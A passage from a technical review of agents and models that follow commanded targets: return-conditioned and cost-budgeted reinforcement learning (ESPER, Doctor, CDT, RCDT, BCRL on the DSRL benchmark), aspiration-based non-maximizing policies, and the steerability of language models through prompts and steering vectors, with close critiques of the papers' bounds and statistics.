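In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 percent chance of never playing in the rightmost column. According to Paster and colleagues, the ordinary agent sometimes played as if the opponent would make this mistake. ESPER's best average was 0.99 on a scale from −1 (always losing) to 1 (always winning). The ordinary agent did worse, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives its best average as 0.8 in a table and 0.2 in the text.

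ESPER has to learn a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can depend heavily on the training settings. It is most attractive when chance affects outcomes and the operator cares about average performance.

### A limit on the shortfall

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved how far a return-conditioned agent can fall short of its target on average. For an episode of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the bound is

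$$\text{target} - \text{average return} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

At least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes from each starting state must earn exactly the target, so $\alpha$ measures data coverage. The role of chance is limited by $\epsilon$, which is the highest probability allowed, in any state, that an action has anything other than its usual result. The bound also assumes unlimited data, a network that learns it perfectly, and a target that falls by each reward earned, as the return-to-go does.

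In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ and the bound are both zero, so the agent does not fall short on average. This holds however rare the matching episodes are, as long as $\alpha$ is above zero. Even a little randomness makes the bound grow quickly.

| Steps | Coverage $\alpha$ | Chance $\epsilon$ | Bound on the shortfall | Highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 10 |
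| 10 | 10% | 1% | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 10.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 12,000 | 1,000 |

Only the bound in the first row rules anything out, because the other three are no lower than the highest possible return, which the shortfall can never exceed. A bound is informative only when $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 2)H$ is below 1. For an episode of 1,000 steps with 10 percent coverage, an unusual result must occur less than once in 12,000 steps.

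The bound can be loose, as it is in the two-action gamble. There, $\alpha$ is 0.55, because 55 percent of the recorded episodes earned 1 point, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. After rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and converting back, the bound is 4.2 points, while the real shortfall is 0.9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples where the real shortfall is within a constant factor of the bound, so no general proof could tighten it much.

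The bound also covers only half of what a test of commandability needs, because it limits how far an agent falls below its target but not how far it overshoots.

Limited data adds a further error from imperfect learning. The researchers' bound on the data-dependent part of this error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many episodes. Coverage can also be very poor in a deterministic environment. In one of their examples, the recorded player rarely takes the most rewarding action, and a return above half the maximum occurs in fewer than one in $10^{H/2}$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps, or one in ten billion for 20 steps.

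Such a return may be rare only because the agent learns from whole episodes. If one recorded episode begins well and another ends well, return conditioning generally can't combine them. Methods that estimate the value of individual actions can, which is one reason to add a critic to an agent that takes a target.

### Targets that the data barely covers

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such value estimates while the agent is running. At each step, its system, Doctor, samples several targets close to the requested one and proposes an action for each. It then estimates the return from each action and takes the one whose estimate is closest to the requested target.

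A test of Doctor on thin data removed the highest-scoring episodes from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, then requested returns in sparsely covered parts of the remaining range (interpolation) and above its maximum (extrapolation). The Decision Transformer often strayed from the requested return in the sparse parts. A transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of episodes was usually closer, and Doctor was the closest.

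*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that extrapolation is a different problem from interpolation, because the training objective doesn't constrain what an agent does with a target far above the scores in its data. Doctor's selection rule provides a sensible default for such targets. If every proposed action has an estimated value below the target, the closest one is also the highest, so the agent tries to do as well as it can.

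Removing the value check raised Doctor's average error from 16.2 to 26.2 on HalfCheetah's medium data, from 10.4 to 12.9 on Hopper's and from 12.0 to 28.6 on Walker2d's. These results come from only three training seeds, so the difference on Hopper could easily be chance. In a separate test on Hopper, when Doctor proposed two actions per step, it behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned agent. It followed targets more closely as the number of proposed actions rose to 300.

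Pei and colleagues also prove a bound for a single decision. If the best proposed action has a true value within $\rho$ of the target, and every value estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$ (here an estimation error, not the role of chance), the chosen action misses by at most

$$\rho + 2\epsilon$$

For example, with $\rho = 3$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the miss is at most 7 points. Proposing more actions can reduce the 3 points from $\rho$, but only a better critic can reduce the other 4. The bound doesn't apply to a whole episode, because estimation errors can build up from step to step.

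Low targets also need a feasibility check. In the maze example, the agent was given targets of 10, 40 and 80 and scored 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. The lowest target may have been impossible to hit, so the miss doesn't show that the agent ignored it. The reward at each of the 300 steps is $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the distance from the goal. To score only 10, the agent would have to stay about 3.4 units away for the whole episode, and the maze may be too small for that.

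### Aiming for an average instead of a maximum

Most of these systems learn to follow targets from recorded behavior. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) instead shows how to calculate a policy that is guaranteed to average a given total, if any policy can. Jobst Heitzig, a coauthor, leads SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize.

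The motive for this work is safety. An agent that maximizes a slightly wrong score may take extreme actions to raise it. If the agent only has to reach a given total, it can usually do so in many ways, and its designers can favor cautious ones, such as actions with few side effects.

For a single score, the method first works out the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy could achieve from each state. Every value in between is a feasible target for the average, because the agent can choose randomly between a low-scoring and a high-scoring policy. Let $e$ be the expected total that the agent wants from action $a$ in state $s$. If the action leads to state $s'$, the simplest version of the method sets the new target

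$$e' = V_{\min}(s') + \frac{e - Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s,a)}\,\big(V_{\max}(s') - V_{\min}(s')\big)$$

$Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest expected totals after taking the action, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest from the new state onward. The fraction is the old target's position between $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$. The new target has the same relative position between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, so it is always feasible.

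For example, suppose an agent with a target of 6 opens a door and has an even chance of entering a small room, where it can earn 0 to 4 points, or a large room, where it can earn 0 to 20. Its expected total before opening the door can be anything from 0 to 12, so a target of 6 is exactly halfway. The agent therefore aims for the halfway point in each room, 2 in the small one and 10 in the large one, which average 6. An agent that kept its target of 6 in both rooms would get at most 4 in the small room and 6 in the large one, and so would average at most 5.

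The agent can also use an action that can't reach the target by itself. If its preferred action allows expected totals from 2 to 4 and the target is 5, it can alternate at random with a second action that allows 6 to 9. It picks each action half the time and aims for 4 after the first and 6 after the second, so its expected total is 5.

The guarantee requires a complete and correct model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome. The environment must also have finitely many states, and no state can recur. Few real tasks meet these conditions. Dima and colleagues report that early experiments with learned estimates look promising for a single score, but a learned version would not have the same guarantee.

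The guarantee also covers only the average score, but an operator may want each run to land close to the target. In the example with two rooms, the agent earns either 2 or 10 points, so every run misses by 4 even though the average is 6. The agent that kept its target of 6 would average only 5, but it would hit the target in the large room and miss by 2 in the small one. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that keep the variance low, but in this example no policy can average 6 without missing the target in some runs.

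## Agents told how much cost they may incur

To test whether an agent responds to its cost budget, a tester must run it under several budgets. Researchers mostly do this on DSRL, a 2023 benchmark with recorded episodes for 38 simulated tasks. In some tasks a robot has to reach goals without entering hazardous areas, in others it has to run without breaking a speed limit, and in nine the agent drives a car through traffic. The agent learns only from the recordings, and the tester then runs it in the simulator.

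DSRL's tasks come from three simulators. The budgets are 20, 40 and 80 per episode in SafetyGym, and 10, 20 and 40 in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive. The tester divides the cost by the budget:

$$\text{normalized cost} = \frac{\text{average cost per episode}}{\text{budget}}$$

A value above 1 means the agent exceeded its budget on average. The benchmark also rescales returns so that 0 is the lowest return in the recordings and 1 is the highest.

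The published score for a task is an average over the three budgets and several training seeds. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used five seeds. Brahmanage and Kumar used three and ran 20 episodes per seed and budget. In both papers, an agent counts as safe on a task if its averaged normalized cost is below 1.

### What the average hides

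The table compares two imaginary agents. One always incurs a cost of 30, and the other uses 87.5 percent of whatever budget it gets.

| Budget | Cost of the constant agent | Normalized | Cost of the obedient agent | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 17.5 | 0.875 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 35 | 0.875 |
| 80 | 30 | 0.375 | 70 | 0.875 |
| Average | | 0.875 | | 0.875 |

Both agents get the same score and count as safe, although the constant agent ignored the command and exceeded the tightest budget by 50%. With these budgets, an agent that ignores the command passes if its cost is below about 34. An agent could even incur nearly three times one budget and pass, if it incurred almost no cost under the other two.

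A score just below 1 is a particularly good reason to suspect that the agent exceeded a budget. If the average over three budgets is $A$ and the agent met all three, its normalized cost must have been at least $3A - 2$ under each. An agent that scores 0.99 therefore either exceeded at least one budget or used between 97 and 100 percent of all three, which would take remarkable precision.

Testers should report the cost, the return and the violation rate for each budget separately. This requires no extra experiments, because they have to test every budget anyway.

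### One agent for many budgets

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the Decision Transformer to take two numbers as its command, a desired return and a cost. Both count down during the episode. A tester can try another budget by changing only the starting cost.

Brahmanage and Kumar describe three methods from 2025 that handle budgets differently. CAPS trains several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget. LSPC trains a generative model that approximates the most cautious behavior, then trains a policy to earn reward within that model's limits. CCAC is similar but also gives the generative model the remaining budget.

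Brahmanage and Kumar's own method, budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL, March 2026), is the one described earlier that allows only actions whose lowest expected future cost fits the remaining budget. Every recorded step can serve as a training example for many budgets. The training program draws a random budget at least as large as the estimated cost of the recorded action and treats the step as an example of acting under that budget.

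RCDT, which Bai and colleagues published in February 2026, uses the same two numbers as CDT but changes the training. The table gives average normalized return, then average normalized cost.

| Method | Tested by | SafetyGym | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Brahmanage and Kumar | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | same | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
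| CCAC | same | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | same | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | same | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| CDT | Bai and colleagues | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.95 |
| RCDT | same | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 |

BCRL's average cost was below the budget on all 38 tasks. RCDT's was below the budget on 29 of 34, and on nine of those 29 it was at least 95% of the budget. RCDT's worst result was 2.46 times the budget, on a task where a simulated car drives in circles. Bai and colleagues left out four button-pressing tasks, on which CDT averaged about 1.6 times the budget in the other paper.

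CCAC used only 7 percent of its budgets on MetaDrive but earned a lower return than the worst recorded episode, so its cost and return need to be read together. The pattern was similar when Brahmanage and Kumar tested several methods on ship navigation in the Singapore Strait. CCAC had the lowest rate of close encounters with other ships, 11 percent, but never reached its destination. BCRL had a rate of 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for the human captains, and reached the destination in 88 percent of episodes.

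Neither paper reports DSRL results separately for each budget, so their results don't show how much any of these agents responds to its budget. The only results for individual budgets come from a small grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could compute the best possible policy exactly. Given the environment's true probabilities, their method kept the average cost within both budgets they tried. It earned slightly less reward than the best policy when moves often went astray, and the gap closed as moves became more reliable.

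Comparisons between the two papers are also risky, because they report different results for CDT. Bai and colleagues retrained it with its authors' code and recommended settings, while Brahmanage and Kumar copied its results from an earlier publication. On six of the 34 shared tasks, CDT counts as safe in one paper and unsafe in the other. On one box-pushing task, its normalized cost was 1.69 in the first paper and 0.65 in the second. That gap is larger than most differences between methods in the table.

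### A cost of 0.79 with a spread of 2.10

For one of the button tasks, Brahmanage and Kumar report BCRL's normalized cost as 0.79 ± 2.10, but they don't say what the ± 2.10 measures. The usual possibilities are the standard deviation between training seeds, between combinations of seed and budget, or between single episodes. It can't be a range of plausible averages, because that range would extend below zero and costs are never negative.

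Arithmetic can rule out some of these. If $n$ numbers are never negative and have a mean of $m$, their standard deviation is largest when all but one of them are zero, and it then equals

$$s_{\max} = m\sqrt{n}$$

The spread of three seed averages with a mean of 0.79 can be at most 1.37, so the spread of 2.10 must measure something else. The limit for nine averages, one per seed and budget, is 2.37, so 2.10 could be their spread. But another entry, for a variant of BCRL on a pushing task, is 0.88 ± 2.85, which exceeds the limit of 2.64 for nine averages with that mean. The spread must therefore include differences between single episodes, presumably all 180 of them (20 for each combination of three seeds and three budgets).

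If so, the spread reveals something about the worst episodes. A set of nonnegative costs with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ must include at least one value of

$$m + \frac{s^2}{m} = 0.79 + \frac{2.10^2}{0.79} \approx 6.4$$

At least one episode therefore cost more than six times its budget, on a task where the agent counts as safe.

Even the conclusion about the average is uncertain. If the 180 episodes were independent, the standard error would be $2.10/\sqrt{180}$, or 0.16, and the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.48 to 1.10. The real interval is probably wider because the episodes come from only three trained agents.

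CDT's entry for the same task is 1.68 ± 0.13. The copied ± 0.13 may measure the spread between seeds, so it does not show that CDT is steadier. The paper also gives two inconsistent definitions of normalized cost. The main text divides cost by the budget, which fits the way the paper labels agents as safe or unsafe. An appendix uses a task's lowest and highest costs instead, and under that definition a value of 1 would not mark the budget.

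### Why matching the budget is the wrong aim

CDT's training treats the cost as a target. Suppose the recordings contain two kinds of episode that earn 80 points, one with a cost of 15 and the other 40. An agent told "80 points, cost 40" learns to imitate the second kind. It matches its command but causes 25 more units of harm without earning any more points. An agent that treated 40 as a ceiling would imitate the first kind.

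Matching the limit on average also leaves no safety margin. If episode costs scatter evenly around a limit of 40, about half exceed it, so an operator would have to ask the agent for a cost below the real limit.

Bai and colleagues observe that CDT's costs tend to cluster around the budget, but on the five tasks with a speed limit, CDT used 30 percent of its budget or less in their tests.

RCDT changes the training in three ways to favor cheap, high-scoring behavior over exact matches. It gives each recorded episode a weight that depends on its return $R$ and cost $C$:

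$$W = e^{\alpha R} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (c_{\text{lim}} - C)}}$$

The first factor grows with the return. The second is close to 1 for episodes whose cost is well below the reference cost $c_{\text{lim}}$ and close to 0 for those whose cost is far above it. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly return and cost count. A critic also rewards actions with a high estimated return, and a penalty discourages actions with a high estimated cost.

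The penalty seems to lower cost without lowering return. On three of the speed-limit tasks, a version without it had the same return as the full method but a higher normalized cost, for example 0.82 instead of 0.46 for a simulated swimmer. Discarding the costly episodes works less well. An agent that imitated only the safe recordings had an average return of 0.40 on SafetyGym, compared with 0.59 for RCDT.

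The desired return also affects the result. If an operator asks for a return that no agent can earn within the budget, the two commands conflict, and the agent may exceed the budget or fall short of the return. A tester should therefore try more than one desired return and report the one used with each budget.

### Return and cost together

The bound on the shortfall from a return target has a counterpart for agents with two numbers. Bai and colleagues extend its assumptions to cost, with $\epsilon$ again limiting the role of chance. From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes must have exactly the desired return and exactly the commanded cost. For episodes of $H$ steps, the theorem then states

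$$\text{desired return} - \text{average return} \le K\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

$$\text{commanded cost} - \text{average cost} \le K\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $K$ is a constant. The second line, as printed, limits the wrong side. It prevents the agent from spending much less than the command, but an agent told to incur 20 that incurs 200 satisfies it easily, because the left side is −180. A safety guarantee has to limit the average cost minus the commanded cost.

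The appendix proves only the line about return and describes the proof for cost as analogous. Its steps limit the size of the gap in both directions. They compare the agent's action sequences with recorded ones that hit the command exactly, and then bound the largest possible error from the rest. The same reasoning therefore seems to give the missing inequality,

$$\text{average cost} - \text{commanded cost} \le K'\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

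where $K'$ also depends on the highest cost of a single step. Bai and colleagues neither state nor prove this version, so it needs a written proof before anyone relies on it.

Even the corrected bound would rarely guarantee much. For example, with 1,000 steps, coverage of 1 percent, an unusual result once in a million steps and a constant of 1, it allows an average overrun of 102, about five times a budget of 20.

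A low cost with a high return is the hardest command because its share $\alpha$ is small. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 recorded episodes have the desired return and 10 percent have the desired cost. If the two were unrelated, about ten episodes would have both. But in most safety tasks, the behavior that earns reward also causes cost. For example, a robot that earns points for speed collides more often when it moves fast. Perhaps only one episode has both, so $1/\alpha$ is 1,000, compared with 10 for either number alone. If no episode has both, the theorem doesn't apply.

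An experiment with less training data partly supports this explanation. Bai and colleagues removed the 40 percent of episodes with the highest returns and retrained both agents. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, CDT's normalized cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64, while its return fell only from 0.97 to 0.86. RCDT's cost rose from 0.08 to 0.75, with a similar drop in return. The pattern was inconsistent on Walker2d, where CDT's cost rose from 0.03 to 0.86 when the researchers removed 30 percent of the episodes but was 0.00 when they removed 40 percent. The paper doesn't report the spread of these results, so such jumps may be due to chance.

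### Updating the budget when costs depend on luck

CDT subtracts each cost from the remaining budget, which can leave an agent with a budget that it can't meet. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1.5 and can open a door at no cost. The door is equally likely to lead to an empty room, where the agent can avoid all further cost, or a crowded one, where even the most careful policy averages a cost of 2. The lowest expected cost after opening the door is 1, so the action fits the budget. But if the room is crowded, the remaining 1.5 is not enough.

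Brahmanage and Kumar solve this with a different update. Let $\delta$ be the current budget, $Q(s,a)$ the lowest expected cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s')$ the lowest expected cost from the new state, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The new budget is

$$\delta' = V(s') + \frac{\delta - Q(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the agent's budget is 0.5 in the empty room and 2.5 in the crowded one. Both budgets are feasible, and they average 1.5. Dima and colleagues' method for score targets adjusts the target after a chance event for the same reason. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent following this budget rule stays within its original budget on average if that budget is feasible and the cost estimates are exact.

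The rule gives unlucky runs a larger allowance, so it suits only limits on the average.

In the DSRL tests, the agents used yet another rule, which spreads the unused budget evenly over the remaining steps. If $d$ is the budget for the whole episode and $c$ is the cost so far, the agent's input at step $t$ of $H$ is

$$\delta = \frac{d - c}{H - t} \times \frac{1 - \gamma^{H-t}}{1 - \gamma}$$

With a budget of 20 over 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the input starts at 2.0. An agent that has incurred a cost of 10 by the halfway point still gets about 2.0, while one that has incurred 18 gets only 0.4. This is a reasonable way to spread the cost over the steps, but the proof doesn't cover it.

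### When training cost and test cost differ

An agent can meet a cost limit in training and exceed it in use, partly because the cost measured in training may be a different quantity from the cost measured in use. RCDT's training program strengthens the penalty when its cost estimate is above 10 and weakens it when the estimate is below 10. This estimate is the cost still to come, averaged over many moments in the recordings, rather than the total for an episode. Ignoring discounting, an agent that incurs a cost of 20 evenly over an episode has 20 still to come at the start and none at the end, which averages 10.

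Bai and colleagues used the value 10 for every task, although the test budgets ranged from 10 to 80. They describe it as a reference level for training, not a limit. But the penalty applies whatever cost the agent is told to incur, so it could push the agent toward similar costs under every budget. Separate results for each budget would show whether this happened.

A guarantee about training can also fail to cover the finished agent. Simsir and colleagues train agents for one fixed budget of 25 and adjust a similar penalty according to the cost of recent episodes. They prove that the average of these observed costs approaches the budget or falls below it as training continues, unless the penalty reaches its maximum. An agent that alternated between costs of 5 and 45 during training would satisfy this bound because its average would be 25, but the final version could have a cost of 45. They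 state that the result doesn't guarantee that any particular policy or episode is within the budget.

Agents trained on recordings may also have wrong cost estimates. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training BCRL's cost estimator after 20 percent of its usual steps, the normalized cost on one car-driving task was 2.79, compared with 0.50 after full training. They call the overall effect of weaker estimates minor, which is fair for some of their six tasks but not for this one. On another task, where a ball has to run down a corridor, changing one setting of the estimator from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the normalized cost from 0.07 to 3.09. A developer without a simulator would struggle to know which setting was safe.

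Selecting the final agent by its test results can hide such problems. The original LSPC study ran the agent in the simulator every 20,000 training steps and reported the best version. Brahmanage and Kumar repeated this procedure over a million training steps, and LSPC's normalized cost on the driving tasks averaged 0.40. When they trained it for the benchmark's standard 200,000 steps and tested only the last version, the average was 1.24. The longer training may explain part of the difference. But a developer who has only recordings can't pick the best version this way, so the last version's score better indicates the cost to expect in use.

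## Language models asked for a given style or degree

Style has no unit, unlike a cost budget, which can be measured in collisions or dollars. People who ask a language model for a more formal text also rarely say how formal it should be. To score such requests, a tester must first put style on a numerical scale. The text-rewriting study by Chang and colleagues, cited earlier, is the most thorough attempt to do this.

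### Rewriting texts along four scales

Besides reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length, the study scored formality. That score counts parts of speech, on the theory that formal writing depends less on context:

$$F = \frac{(\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles}) - (\text{pronouns} + \text{verbs} + \text{adverbs} + \text{interjections}) + 100}{2}$$

Each term is a percentage of the words in the text. A text with many nouns and few pronouns gets a high score, whatever its tone.

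The 64 source texts came from news articles, Reddit posts, English novels and recaps of television shows, and each had 32 goals. For every goal, a program picked three of the four properties at random and moved each up or down by 0.1 to 0.7 on its scale. The prompt named the three changes and told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen3, and smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. (The researchers reported o1-mini and o3-mini separately, because these often refused or broke off.)

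The median total error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for random levels of all four properties. Random levels are a lenient baseline. Under the study's rule for picking goals, a model that returned every text unchanged would have an error of roughly 0.66 if the source texts covered the scales evenly, and Llama-3.3-70B's error was only about a third smaller than that.

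Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration, the relative error along the requested direction, was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, hardly improved. The lowest median orthogonality of any model was 0.718, for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with an average of 0.85 for a change in a random direction.

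When the prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B for a harder text without mentioning formality, the text usually became more formal too. The model's error was 0.535 on requests that went against this pattern, such as "harder to read but less formal", and 0.404 on requests that went along with it. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models showed the same gap. The formulas for difficulty and formality don't require the two to rise together, since short sentences full of nouns score as both easy and formal.

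The models may have learned the link from ordinary writing, where difficult texts tend to be formal. But a small analysis of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the model also adds links of its own. Chang and colleagues predicted each rewrite's scores from its source text and instructions, then examined the prediction errors. Many properties that rose together in the source texts moved in opposite directions in these errors.

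All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. Some evidence suggests that the problem persists. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, from September 2026, reports that texts in its pilot runs came out too short, and that the shortfall grew as the requested reading level fell. Its system compensates by asking for more words than the user wants, using a separate factor for each reading level.

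### What more attempts and more training changed

Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt gave specific editing advice and left out the instruction to change nothing else, but its side effects remained severe.

Picking the best of several attempts worked better. The best of four rewrites by this small model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's single attempt. So the model could produce closer rewrites but rarely did. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median by at most 0.031. The method needs a readout that can rank the attempts.

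The researchers then trained the same model by reinforcement learning, with the total error as the penalty. They simplified the task to two properties, difficulty and formality, and tested the model with 1,024 requests on 64 texts it had not seen in training. The table gives averages. Overlap is the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences two texts share and equals 1 for an exact copy.

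| Llama 3.1 8B | Total error | Orthogonality | Overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.147 | 0.864 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.121 | 0.761 |
| After training, one attempt | 0.119 | 0.160 | 0.529 |

A single attempt by the trained model beat the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Side effects appear slightly worse after training, but the untrained model's copies of the source, described earlier, have no side effects and so lower its average. Without those copies, its average orthogonality would have been about 0.169. The trained model didn't copy the source, so among texts that were actually rewritten, side effects fell slightly.

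Training nearly closed the gap in average orthogonality between requests that followed the usual pattern and requests that went against it, but almost entirely because the first, easier kind got worse. The average for those requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, while the average for the others improved only from 0.330 to 0.317. The smaller gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for Chang and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the model had learned to control the two properties more independently. The loss of copying may account for some of the decline on the easier requests.

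One rewrite shows how such side effects arise. Asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". Formality fell by 17.3 points, as intended. But filler words lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the measured reading difficulty by 3.9 grade levels, while shorter words lowered it by only 1.2. A person probably wouldn't find the new version harder to read.

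### What a model can produce and what users can get

A model that needs many attempts to produce a good rewrite has the ability but doesn't deliver it on request. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, built a test around this distinction. Let $r^*$ be the value to a user of the best output imaginable, $r^*_m$ the value of the best output that model $m$ can produce, and $r$ the value of what the user ends up with. The user's total loss then has two parts:

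$$r^* - r = \underbrace{(r^* - r^*_m)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_m - r)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

To measure the second part alone, the researchers had a model generate an output and asked a person to get the same model to reproduce it. The goal is an output the model has already produced, so the first gap is zero.

In the main experiment, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images with ten image generators. Each person saw a goal image and had five attempts at a prompt. Other people judged 60 percent of the reproductions unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10 percent. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

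Poor descriptions only partly explained why the generated images differed from the goal images. In 54 percent of cases, judges thought a person's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the generator produced. Letting people choose the random seed as well as the prompt made no significant difference.

Even the modest progress people made over five attempts was partly luck. Vafa and colleagues had a language model write variations of each person's first prompt without seeing any image. With as many attempts as the person had, the best variations achieved 52 percent of the improvement people made from their first to their best attempt. With 20 attempts, they achieved 87 percent.

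In a smaller experiment with text, five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone. Then 62 people tried to get the same models to reproduce 118 of these rewritten headlines. They were not allowed to use words from the goal headline, so they could not dictate it. Of the judges' ratings, 18 percent were "very satisfied", and the last attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 47 percent of the time.

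This test is harsh because someone who wants a funnier headline would accept many different ones, and could also ask for a specific word. The low satisfaction therefore overstates how often real users fail. The test's harshness is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress over five attempts, although similarity between short headlines is hard to judge, and noisy judgments pull the rate toward 50 percent.

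The researchers also show that a steerability score is easy to inflate by limiting what a model can produce. When they restricted an image generator to a single random seed, people could steer it more accurately, but it could produce fewer of the images that people might want. A generator with only one possible output would get a perfect steerability score even though it would be nearly useless.

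People steered an image generator better by choosing between images than by rewriting prompts. In a study with 500 participants, some people typed one prompt and then chose repeatedly between their current image and two suggested variations. When a system trained on simulated choices suggested the variations, the image improved in 74 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for people who rewrote their prompts, and the average improvement was about twice as large. The study used an old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the result suggests that some of the steerability gap comes from having to put a visual goal into words.

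### Steering vectors at different strengths

Developers with access to a model's activations can add a steering vector to them instead of giving an instruction in words. The vector's strength, $\alpha$, specifies the desired degree and seems to offer the continuous control that prompts lack.

A given steering strength has no fixed meaning, though, because activations differ in length. Adding a vector of length 10 is a large change where activations have a length of 20 and a small one where they have a length of 200. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length and tests values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Even with this scaling, the choice of layer matters. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), which used vectors to change the language of the output, steering at the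 last layer tested had almost no success at any strength.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what should happen as the strength increases. They analyzed the most common kind of vector, the average activation on texts that show a concept minus the average on texts that don't. For each token $z$ (a word or part of one), let $M(z)$ be the average logarithm of its probability after texts with the concept, minus the same average after texts without it. In their simplified model, steering changes the token's probability from $p_0(z)$ to

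$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Suppose the concept is joy and the model can choose only between "table", "happy" and "ecstatic", with $M$ values of 0, 2 and 3.

| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 51% |
| 2 | 9% | 53% | 39% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 33% | 66% | 99% |

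As the push toward joyful words gets stronger, the probability of a joyful word rises along an S-shaped curve. The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because that of "ecstatic" grows faster. With a strong enough push, one word gets nearly all the probability. Real transformers rescale their activations before choosing a token, so a very large push outweighs everything else in them and the output stops depending on the prompt.

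The theory also predicts the cost to the model's general performance. The measure is cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. For small strengths, the increase is

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \overline{\text{Var}(M)}$$

where the last term is the variance of $M$ over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage, while the effect on the concept roughly doubles. Weak steering is cheap for what it achieves.

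Tests on eleven models largely agreed. A judge model classified samples at each strength by whether the concept was present, and the share of positive verdicts mostly followed an S-curve. In some cases it did not follow this curve because a punctuation mark became the most likely token. Cross-entropy rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at extreme strengths.

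A model can include a concept in its answer more easily than it can perform a behavior well. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from double spacing to narcissism, and had GPT-4.1 score how well each answer showed the behavior. As the steering strength increased, the scores rose, peaked and then fell. Past the peak, answers probably still contained words related to the behavior but no longer made enough sense to show it.

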